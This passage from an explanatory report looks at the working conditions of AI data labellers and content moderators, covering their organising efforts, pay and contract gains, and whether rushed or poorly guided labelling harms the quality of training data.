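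In Kenya, Perrigo's earlier reporting on Facebook's moderators led to a lawsuit against the company and a vote to form a union, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The lawsuit was still ongoing in May 2025. In April 2025, moderators from nine countries launched an international union alliance. Social media moderators often share an employer with people who label data for AI, as they did at Sama.

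Workers have won some improvements by organising, without going to court. In 2023, Google's search raters won their first pay rise, from as little as $10 an hour to $14. The following year, a group of Google Help contractors at Accenture agreed a contract that guarantees remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks' severance pay, and bans software that monitors keystrokes. Organising is harder for professionals on platforms like Mercor, because they don't know most of their colleagues, many stay for only one project, and the vendor can recruit replacements anywhere in the world.

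### Whether bad conditions make bad data

Workers describe conditions that could lower the quality of the data. The Telus rater with five minutes to judge a three-hour video loses money by watching more of it. GlobalLogic expected its content moderators to be 97% accurate but forbade them to ask each other too many questions. At Outlier, a reviewer without a business background marked down answers from a worker who had one. Managers didn't correct the mistake and advised the worker to make up for it by completing more good tasks.

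Labellers may also lack the guidance to do the job well, whatever they are paid. One labeller at Sama asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous, and the document containing the question has no reply. In late 2024, Google stopped encouraging raters to skip specialised prompts they couldn't judge, and told them to rate the parts they understood.

Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic super rater, described instructions to ask Gemini about unfamiliar subjects instead of spending an hour researching them. If Google trained Gemini on such ratings, the human feedback it paid for would partly reflect Gemini's own answers.

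High turnover could do further damage, because a vendor that replaces its labellers has to teach the new ones what the buyer wants. The median respondent in the American survey had been with their employer for a year. The first batches of a contract are already used largely for calibration, and changing staff halfway through would presumably mean repeating some of that work.

This evidence comes mostly from workers' accounts of their own projects, though it is plausible and fits the mathematical argument that a little more attention can be worth many more labels. Developers check the data they buy and discard some of it, so careless labels may raise the cost of the data more than they harm the finished model. Better pay alone may not prevent careless labels. The retail specialist on one of Mercor's professional projects turned to chatbots for help after her time limit had fallen by more than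 half.

An experiment could separate these effects by giving the same comparisons, with known answers, to labellers with different pay rates and time limits. No vendor or developer appears to have published one. Telus already tests its raters every week on quality-control tasks, so such companies may well have much of the necessary data.
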